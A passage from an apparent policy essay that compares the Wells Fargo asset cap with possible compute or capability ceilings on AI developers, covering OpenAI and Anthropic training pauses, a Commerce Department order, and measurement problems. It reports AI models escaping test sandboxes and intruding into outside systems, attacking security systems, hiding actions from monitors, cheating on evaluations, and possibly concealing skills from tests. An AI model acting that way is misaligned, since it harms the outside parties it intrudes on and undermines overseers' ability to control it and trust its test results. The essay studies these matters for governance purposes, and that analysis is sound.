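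OpenAI immediately stopped its researchers from running frontier models in research clusters if the models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed the affected work piece by piece to decide what could safely restart. During this review, on 7 August, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on dangerous capabilities. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack, but the framework required OpenAI to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

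OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for doing tasks well. These tasks often involve running code or using tools, so a model in a poorly isolated environment can do real damage. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, as did other research and work on products for customers.

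Before ending the pause, OpenAI required stronger isolation of its research environments from the internet, wider monitoring and better evidence that its models behaved as intended. In the new monitoring, detectors inspect a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot conclusively dismiss it as false within 30 minutes, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers. The safeguards therefore use extra compute for as long as they run, which a developer could save by relaxing them after the pause.

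*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. OpenAI had also tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving an assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of the tests when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. This is relevant evidence, but OpenAI designed the test, set the standard and decided that its own model had met it.

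The second pause began on 20 September, just over three weeks after the large run had restarted. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause it set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. Some reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses before resuming, but the escapes mean that the August repairs had not fully secured the environments.

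On 23 October, OpenAI said it had resumed training more than three weeks earlier (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). The previous day, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review from earlier in the year. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches. Under the 2018 order, Wells Fargo could not have resumed growing just by giving its own assurance that it had fixed its problems.

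### Anthropic's pauses and its change of policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pausing the training of powerful models if their capabilities outpaced its safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic could make this change alone because the pledge was voluntary, whereas Wells Fargo needed its supervisors' permission to change even the plans it had written itself.

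Anthropic still slowed parts of its work that spring. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had been producing reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and settings in which a model practises, faster than it could check them. In April it froze, for about a month, all changes to the environments it was using. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks on which a model could earn its reward by cheating, and reinstated the faulty environments only after fixing them.

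At about the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. These criteria resemble the conditions for lifting the asset cap, except that Anthropic wrote them and decided when its teams had met them.

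The pause that followed the summer's incidents was narrower than OpenAI's. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, which it discovered by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. An outside partner had misconfigured the test environment, so the models could reach the internet even though Anthropic had told them they couldn't. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions online during the institute's own tests.

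In response, Anthropic stopped outside partners from running cybersecurity evaluations on its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks while it built automated systems to detect a model's attempts to escape from its environment. It asked outside testers to isolate their systems, check them before every evaluation and watch the models in real time. By 31 August, its own and outside partners' evaluations had resumed, as had most of the reinforcement learning. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review and others for a better detector. Anthropic resumed this work before completing a planned independent review of the incidents with METR.

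Both companies halted some training, although they seemed to disagree about pausing that month. On 14 August Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted this with OpenAI's decision to pause. Anthropic's post at the end of August showed that it had also halted part of its training. Part of the difference was scope, as Anthropic stopped the environments it considered risky, while OpenAI stopped a whole stage of training for its newest models and then held back its largest run.

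No incident prompted Anthropic's longest pause. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

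UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continued, and that Amodei acknowledged it would make up for some of the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

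The pauses differed widely in scope, but in every case the company that paused decided when to resume. The pauses were short, at 11 days, two weeks, several weeks and a planned minimum of six weeks, whereas the Wells Fargo cap lasted more than seven years. The difference is partly reasonable, because engineers can fix a badly configured network faster than a bank can reorganise its management. But a company that judges its own repairs saves money by deciding they are finished. The September incident at OpenAI came soon after the August restart, which shows why a short pause is weak evidence of a successful repair.

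### Restrictions on releasing a model

The best example of a release restriction is the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026. On 12 June, the department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

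The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and that this could make a cyber weapon work. He said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the partner had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other companies' public models could also find.

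Two weeks later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, allowed Anthropic to release the model to "certain trusted partners", citing significant progress on the risks, Fortune (2026) reported. The controls lasted 18 days in total. The department lifted them entirely on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

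As with the asset cap, a public authority in this episode acted against one company, eased the restriction in stages and ended it once the company had agreed to improvements. But on the day it acted, the Federal Reserve published its order and the conditions for lifting the cap. The Commerce Department had published neither its order nor its reasons when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* urged the department to explain the threat and the steps needed to address it. Anthropic could negotiate, but outsiders could not tell what would be enough to end the restriction.

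The Commerce Department's order was harsher on customers than a growth restriction, because it took the models away from customers who were already relying on them. Under growth restrictions, most of Wells Fargo's depositors kept their accounts, and HDFC Bank's existing cardholders kept their cards.

Developers also hold back models voluntarily. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers at first, and on 28 September it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns. Such restrictions reduce the risk that customers will misuse a model, but they do little about accidents inside the laboratory. The attack on Hugging Face and the intrusions by Claude models happened during evaluations, so banning the models' public release would not have prevented them. A ceiling on training would at least apply at the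 stage when a model first becomes dangerous.

### What American authorities could order today

The June order shows that the US government can act against one developer within hours, but it is less clear whether it had the legal authority. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations, which control what American companies may send abroad. The department can privately inform a company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without the usual public comment period. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Using them to control who could access an AI model was new.

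Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds two weaknesses in the letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June. The department cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as Russia and China, but restricted nationals of every foreign country. It also treated access to the model as an export. The regulations count the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, but someone who sends a question to Fable receives only an answer, not the model's weights, design or source code. The department itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release.

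The department's best reply is probably that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. According to the Harvard essay, this would probably not be enough. The regulations exempt compiled software from the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country, even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. A company sued over the order on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so a court had little time to settle the question.

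Even if the department won in court, it could not impose a compute ceiling. Export controls determine who may receive a technology, and an American developer can train a larger model in an American data centre without exporting anything. The department might slow the developer indirectly by barring foreign employees from working with the model's weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest use of its authority. But this could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the safety problem, while a growth restriction is meant to leave the firm able to fix its own problems.

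The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology over the internet. The bill would give an order like the one in June a firmer legal basis, but it would not limit the amount of compute a domestic developer may use. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would set another condition on release by forbidding companies to deploy an advanced AI system unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme.

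The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, comes closer to the Federal Reserve's method. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, and a developer that broke its published safety promises might be deceiving its customers. The FTC often settles such cases through consent orders, some of which require much more than payment. In 2021 it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed with users' pictures. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for surveillance.

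The FTC could therefore probably include a compute ceiling in an order if the developer agreed to it. Otherwise, the agency would have to prove a violation and show that the ceiling was reasonably related to it. The agency might manage that if a company had lied about the safety of its training runs. It would be much harder if the company had been honest about a dangerous model, because the FTC's legal authority concerns harm to consumers and includes nothing like the Federal Reserve's express power to restrict a firm's growth. The FTC also has no permanent examiners inside the companies it oversees, so it would rely heavily on the developer's reports and outside assessors.

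State laws mostly require disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act makes the largest developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and places its oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. Neither law gives officials the power to cap a developer's training. The reports could still help a regulator decide which developer to restrict, but the regulator would need another law to let it act, and the voluntary White House accord cannot take the place of that law.

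### What the European Commission could order

The European Union's AI Act contains the closest existing counterpart to the Wells Fargo order, although the similarity is limited. Article 93 lets the European Commission request that companies providing general-purpose AI models in the EU take measures to comply with the Act. The Commission can also request measures to reduce risk if its own evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. It can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, a company that does not comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

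The power to restrict or withdraw a model applies to the European market, so an American developer could take its model off that market and continue training a larger one at home. The Commission might instead argue that a ceiling on training is a measure to reduce systemic risk. Article 93 does not define such measures narrowly, but it also does not mention limits on compute or growth, so a developer would have good reason to challenge that reading in court.

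A negotiated ceiling would be easier to defend. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding by decision. A developer could, for instance, offer not to exceed the compute of its largest previous training run until outside reviewers had confirmed that it had fixed the problems. The result would be much like a consent order and, as at Wells Fargo, would require the firm's consent. The Commission's ability to obtain that consent would depend on how much the developer valued its European business.

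### What a new law would have to add

An American law would first need to cover training, not only the release or export of a finished model. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving officials the power to stop or discourage the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. By November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a power to block training as well.

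According to The Decoder, the rules in Anthropic's June framework would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Like the asset thresholds in banking, these thresholds would determine which firms the law covered but would not limit how large those firms could become.

That would require Congress to let an agency restrict one developer's growth because of its failures, and to define which failures justified doing so. These might include an unauthorised intrusion by a model or repeatedly missed deadlines for fixing known weaknesses. Without such a definition, an official could use a growth limit to punish a company for political reasons. Rozenshtein describes similar suspicions about the June order, because the government reportedly planned no such controls on comparably capable models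 and was already fighting Anthropic in court over another matter. Amodei had called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions" days before the letter arrived.

A law would also have to specify how quickly a ceiling could take effect. Wells Fargo's cap took effect at once because the bank consented. A developer that refused to consent could complete a large training run while it waited for a hearing, and a ceiling would then be too late to prevent the danger. An AI agency would need a power like the Federal Reserve's to issue temporary orders before a hearing, but on safety grounds, and the developer would need prompt access to a court. The Commerce Department's letter took effect within hours, but without published standards or a hearing, and it affected the developer's existing customers.

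The law would then need conditions for ending the ceiling and a deadline for the agency to decide whether the developer had met them. Amodei's November proposals would help an agency judge a developer's repairs, because they include mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside the companies with access similar to that of employees. The law would also have to specify the quantity to be limited and how to measure it, because otherwise an agency could not enforce the ceiling and a developer could not plan around it.

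## What a ceiling on an AI developer would measure

The Federal Reserve capped a figure that Wells Fargo already reported on a standard form. AI developers file nothing comparable, so a regulator would first have to choose which of four plausible quantities to cap.

| Quantity | What it counts | Who could supply the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Total consolidated assets, for comparison | Dollars that a banking group owns or is owed | The bank, on a form it already files |
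| Compute per training run | Operations used to make one model, in FLOP | The developer, with a check from the data centre |
| Total compute in a period | All the operations a developer uses in, say, a quarter | The developer and the companies that rent it chips |
| Computing capacity | Operations per second that its chips could perform | Chip sellers, data-centre owners and the developer |
| Capability scores | How well its models do on stated tests | Whoever runs the tests |

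Wells Fargo's total consolidated assets were easy to count and hard to disguise, but they had little to do with its sham accounts. For an AI developer, the quantities that are easiest to count also tend to be the least related to danger.

### Compute per training run

A developer can estimate the compute of a training run before starting it, because it has already chosen the size of the model and the amount of training data. Someone else can check the estimate from the hardware:

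compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds.

A developer training on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would take 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days, to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the developer reported half that amount, a regulator with access to the data centre's records of chips and hours could detect the false report. The regulator could also use those records to stop the run when it reached the limit.

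Some laws already set thresholds in training compute. Maldonado explains in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the EU presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵. Developers may cross these thresholds, but doing so can bring extra duties, which gives large developers a legal reason to track how much compute they use.

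Outsiders could see whether Wells Fargo had grown from its published accounts, but they often have to estimate how much compute an AI developer has used. Epoch AI is a research institute that specialises in such estimates. Its *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, but could not give exact numbers.

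If the estimate is right, a per-run ceiling also has a weakness, because a developer can make a more useful model without using more training compute. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. They then found ways to train models to reason at length before answering, which made extra post-training much more useful. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pretraining needed for a given performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. A regulator that had capped OpenAI at the training compute of GPT-4.5 would therefore probably have allowed GPT-5, which was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

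Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more compute again, once the company had learned to do post-training on a larger scale. A ceiling might have had more effect then, but the regulator could not have known in advance which improvements would need a larger training run.

The order would also have to define what counts as part of a training run. Fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts a finished model with further training, typically takes less than 1% of the compute of pretraining, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). If each round of fine-tuning counted as a separate run, a developer could keep improving a model without approaching the ceiling.

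Distillation creates a larger gap. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of BERT's training compute. Estimates of a distilled model's training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. New York's RAISE Act at first covered distilled models, but the state removed that language in March 2026, as Maldonado reports.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* offers a stricter way of counting compute. A fine-tuned model's total includes the original training, the fine-tuning and the data preparation. A distilled model's total includes the training of the larger model it learned from. If a developer used 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and 2 × 10²⁵ to distill it into a smaller one, the smaller model's total would be 4.2 × 10²⁶.

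This rule is harder to apply when the larger model belongs to a competitor, because the developer may not know how much compute the competitor used. That case is also more worrying, because distilling a competitor's stronger model could take a developer past anything it could train under its ceiling, while distilling its own model mainly produces a cheaper version of what it already has. Under Aguirre's rule, a developer whose largest model had used up the whole allowance also could not fine-tune that model, even to correct dangerous behaviour, unless the order exempted safety work.

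### Why a fixed compute ceiling loosens

Imagine that a regulator holds a hypothetical Developer D to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per run, the size of its largest completed run. Researchers describe the effect of better methods with a quantity called effective compute, which is the compute actually used multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years D's largest permitted run does the work of

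5 × 10²⁶ × gᵗ FLOP

at the old efficiency. If efficiency triples each year, a run two years later does the work of 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If it improves sixfold each year, the figure is 1.8 × 10²⁸. D would have obeyed the order throughout.

Inflation tightens a fixed dollar ceiling on a bank. If prices rise by 3% a year, the same ceiling covers about 6% less business after two years. D's ceiling would instead loosen unless the regulator acted.

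How fast the ceiling would loosen is very uncertain. The table gives the main estimates of yearly efficiency gains, what D's run would be worth after two years at each central figure, and how low the ceiling would have to fall to cancel the gain.

| Estimate | Gain per year (range) | Value of D's run after two years | Ceiling that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho et al., 2024, for pretraining | 3× (1.5–64×) | 4.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
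| Ho et al., December 2025 | 6× (1–50×) | 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Epoch AI newsletter, 2026 | 10× (2–50×) | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20× (2–200×) | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The sixfold estimate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. They then needed to separate the effect of compute from the effect of better methods, so they looked at families of models that one company had trained in the same way at different sizes. Within a family,

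capability = k × log(training compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Across three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, k averaged 0.168, and among the most capable models b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The wide range comes mostly from k. The estimated yearly gain is fourfold based on the LLaMA 2 models and twentyfold based on the LLaMA 3.1 models, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. When they tracked the models with the best methods for their size instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

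MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used a simpler method. For each level of capability, it found the models that had reached that level with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. Across these lines, the compute required fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the author expected it to fall about 20-fold over the following year.

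Other researchers still use lower figures. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study's range of two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses several estimates near threefold, including one based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on science questions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold but calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". The estimates are uncertain because many developers do not publish their training compute, tests become too easy within a few years, and some estimates assume that all laboratories have equally good methods. One critic argued that, because of this last assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than a published estimate.

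D's ceiling might also loosen more slowly than these figures would imply, because some methods save more compute at larger scales. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If measured progress was fast partly because the industry kept using such methods in larger runs, a developer held at one size would miss some of the gain. But Epoch AI suspects that much of the progress comes from better training data, which D could still collect or buy. D could also copy what its rivals had learned if they moved ahead, in which case the relevant estimate might be how much compute followers need to catch up.

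Even a fixed ceiling would probably slow D down. Ho and colleagues found that the most capable models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. They estimated that better methods would add about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) with no increase in compute. At 0.3 units a year, D would need about 22 months to make an improvement that had taken the leading developers one year. That might help if D needed a few months to fix its problems, but it would not stop the danger from growing during a repair as long as Wells Fargo's.

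### A ceiling that falls on a schedule

The regulator could offset better methods by lowering the ceiling each year. To keep the effective compute of D's largest run constant, it would set the limit after t years at

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ gᵗ FLOP.

With g at 3, the limit would be 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP after one year and 5.6 × 10²⁵ after two. It would fall by 67% a year, whereas TD Bank faced a cut of at most 7% for each year it was late. But D would keep its existing models, and only its new runs would have to shrink.

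A falling ceiling on compute makes sense only if more compute still improves performance. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tested whether the effect of compute on scores in MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, had changed since late 2022, and found no statistically significant change. More compute still predicted better scores, even though the amount needed for any given score kept falling.

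Choosing g is the harder problem. If the regulator assumed threefold annual progress and the true rate was sixfold, D's effective compute would still double every year. If the rates were reversed, it would halve every year, and D could soon train only models much weaker than those it already had. A regulator mainly concerned with containing danger would prefer to overestimate progress, while D would have good reason to argue for a lower rate. The current ranges are wide enough to support either side.

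Leaving each change to the regulator's discretion would avoid committing to a number, but officials may not get round to it. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission amend its compute threshold in response to improvements in algorithms and hardware. As of April 2026, the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold, which dated from 2023, even though experts and EU governments had urged it to (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A schedule written into the order would lower the ceiling by default to keep pace with such improvements, and D would have to persuade the regulator to stop lowering it.

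New evidence could still justify changing the schedule. Ho and colleagues tested on simulated data whether their scale could detect a sudden doubling in the speed of progress. It usually did so within two or three months if the data were not too noisy and every model had sped up. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the speed had not changed. That would be accurate enough to prompt a review of the schedule, but not to cut a company's allowance automatically.

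A schedule also cannot continue indefinitely. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A regulator watching one known company would face this problem later than a treaty body searching the world for hidden computers, because it would know whose staff and records to inspect. But small training runs are harder to monitor, and D could do many of them.

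### Total compute in a period

A ceiling on each training run would not limit most of a developer's computing. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found from media reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. Although GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

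A cap on the total would cover these experiments. With less compute for research, D would discover fewer of the efficiency improvements that loosen a per-run ceiling, though it could still use those that others published. The cap would also stop D from replacing one forbidden run with ten smaller ones.

The count would work much like the bank's. D would report the operations its chips performed each quarter, and the regulator would compare the report with the chip-hours on cloud companies' bills. In the earlier example, 100,000 chips would perform about 3.1 × 10²⁶ useful operations in 90 days. The order limiting D should cover the whole corporate group, as the Wells Fargo order did. It would also have to count work done for D by others, because D might pay an outside laboratory to run experiments or produce training data.

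It is much harder to decide whether to count the inference that serves customers. If it counts, a popular product could use up the allowance. D would then have to turn customers away, as Wells Fargo turned away deposits, or save compute by cutting its safety research. If it does not count, D can describe research as customer service. The two are hard to tell apart because reinforcement learning has a model attempt a task many times, and each attempt is inference. Barnett writes that monitoring should ideally distinguish training from inference without being too invasive. For a single developer, separate allowances and inspections of what the chips were doing might be enough.

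A developer can also make a model more capable at inference, by letting it reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model worked longer on each task. The laws and policies it surveys set thresholds for training compute, but none imposes duties based on inference.

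*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, which it admits is imperfect:

a × log(training compute) + b × log(inference compute).

If a and b are equal, a model trained on a hundredth of the compute would get the same result by using a hundred times as much inference. But a regulator would need to choose the weights a and b. Extra attempts probably help more with a mathematics problem whose answer is easy to check than with advice that nobody can verify, so one pair of weights would not suit every task.

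A simpler approach is to limit how much compute D's models may use on a single task. D could enforce this limit on its own servers, but not on copies of a model that others had downloaded. Barnett notes that if a dangerous result needed a very large amount of inference, only large clusters of chips might be able to supply it, and those would be easier to monitor.

### Computing capacity owned or rented

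Capacity is the measure most like a bank's assets, because both are amounts held on a given date rather than used over time. Outsiders can also count it comparatively well. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI had identified the buildings that held only 15% of the chips, but a regulator that could demand D's purchase records and leases would not need to search for D's chips by satellite.

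However, a developer may train its models on a cloud company's chips, which an ownership register would list under the cloud company's name. If the ceiling covered only owned chips, the developer could easily avoid it by renting. The order would have to cover all the capacity that D could use, including reserved cloud services and a partner's computers running D's work, and the cloud companies would have to report too. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Five include reports of how much compute is in use, but only two would make providers check who their customers are.

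The unit also matters, because a limit on the number of chips would loosen as chips became faster, and a limit on spending would loosen as computing became cheaper. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that computing per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. A limit on operations per second avoids both problems if the order also specifies the numerical precision, since chips can perform more operations per second on less precise numbers.

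Measuring a developer's capacity would show little about what it is making. D could use the same chips to serve customers, test safeguards or train a dangerous model. It could also train for longer. The 100,000 chips in the example would perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about five months and 1.3 × 10²⁷ in a year. A ceiling on capacity would therefore limit how fast D could train a model of a given size, but D could still train a larger one by taking more time.

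Measuring computing capacity would give the regulator early warning, because a developer must order chips, arrange electricity and find space in a data centre before it can use more capacity. Suppliers keep their own records of each step. The regulator could also use capacity to check the developer's other reports, since the developer cannot perform more operations in a quarter than its chips allow.

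### Scores on capability tests

The case for capping capability directly is that compute can be a misleading guide to danger. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls training compute an imperfect proxy for risk, since some models trained with a lot of compute may be fairly harmless while some smaller ones may not be. The MIRI draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, says that nobody knows how much training would produce a particularly dangerous model. A capability ceiling would seem to avoid this uncertainty. D could use any amount of compute as long as its models scored below a set level on, for example, a test of breaking into computer systems.

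A score depends on how someone runs the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model Astra scored 62.7% with one harness, the software that connects a model to a test, and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same basic interface and lets it carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

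If the law had set a ceiling of 80%, Astra would have been legal with the Standard harness and illegal with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed, and it did better with no reasoning than with a little. With the Provider Adapter, it scored 96.7% with no reasoning.

A model can cross a ceiling without further training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI let it keep its earlier reasoning and summarised its history instead of deleting the oldest parts. If the ceiling had been a score of 20% on those games, changing these two settings would have put the company in breach.

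A regulator could prescribe one harness, as accounting rules prescribe how to value a loan. That would make scores comparable, which is why ARC Prize uses its Standard harness. But a model in real use may have better tools than the official test allows, so its official score would understate what it could do. If the law instead counted the best score anyone could obtain, a developer could never be sure it was complying, because someone might later find a better harness.

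The second example comes from METR, which measures how long a task a model can handle. Its 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. METR obtained three results from the same tests:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
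|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three results as robust. It still concluded, partly from other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Experts can make such a judgement from mixed evidence, but a court deciding whether D had broken a 50-hour ceiling would need to know which result to use.

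Counting cheating as failure would also reward it, because a model that cheated more often would have a lower measured capability and stay under the ceiling more easily. Yet finding and exploiting a flaw in a test takes skill, and OpenAI's models used a similar skill when they escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

A model could also stay under a ceiling based on average performance in general tests while being unusually good at something dangerous. Ho and colleagues found that one number predicts most test scores fairly well, but that some Claude models did better at coding, and worse at a test involving images, than their overall capability implied. The regulator would therefore need separate limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and any other dangers it wanted to address, each with its own tests and disputes over scoring.

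### Low scores and late results

Developers normally want their models to score well. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted the 99.9% result, and The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that many outlets compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Under a capability ceiling, a developer would instead prefer the harness that produced the lowest score.

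D could also train a model to do badly on the tests that mattered. If the training removed a dangerous skill, the ceiling would have worked. But the training might only hide the skill, and a little fine-tuning could bring it back. The model's own behaviour also casts doubt on test results. METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol showed considerable awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Wells Fargo had no equally easy way to look smaller. It could sell assets, as the Federal Reserve wanted, or commit a crime by falsifying its accounts.

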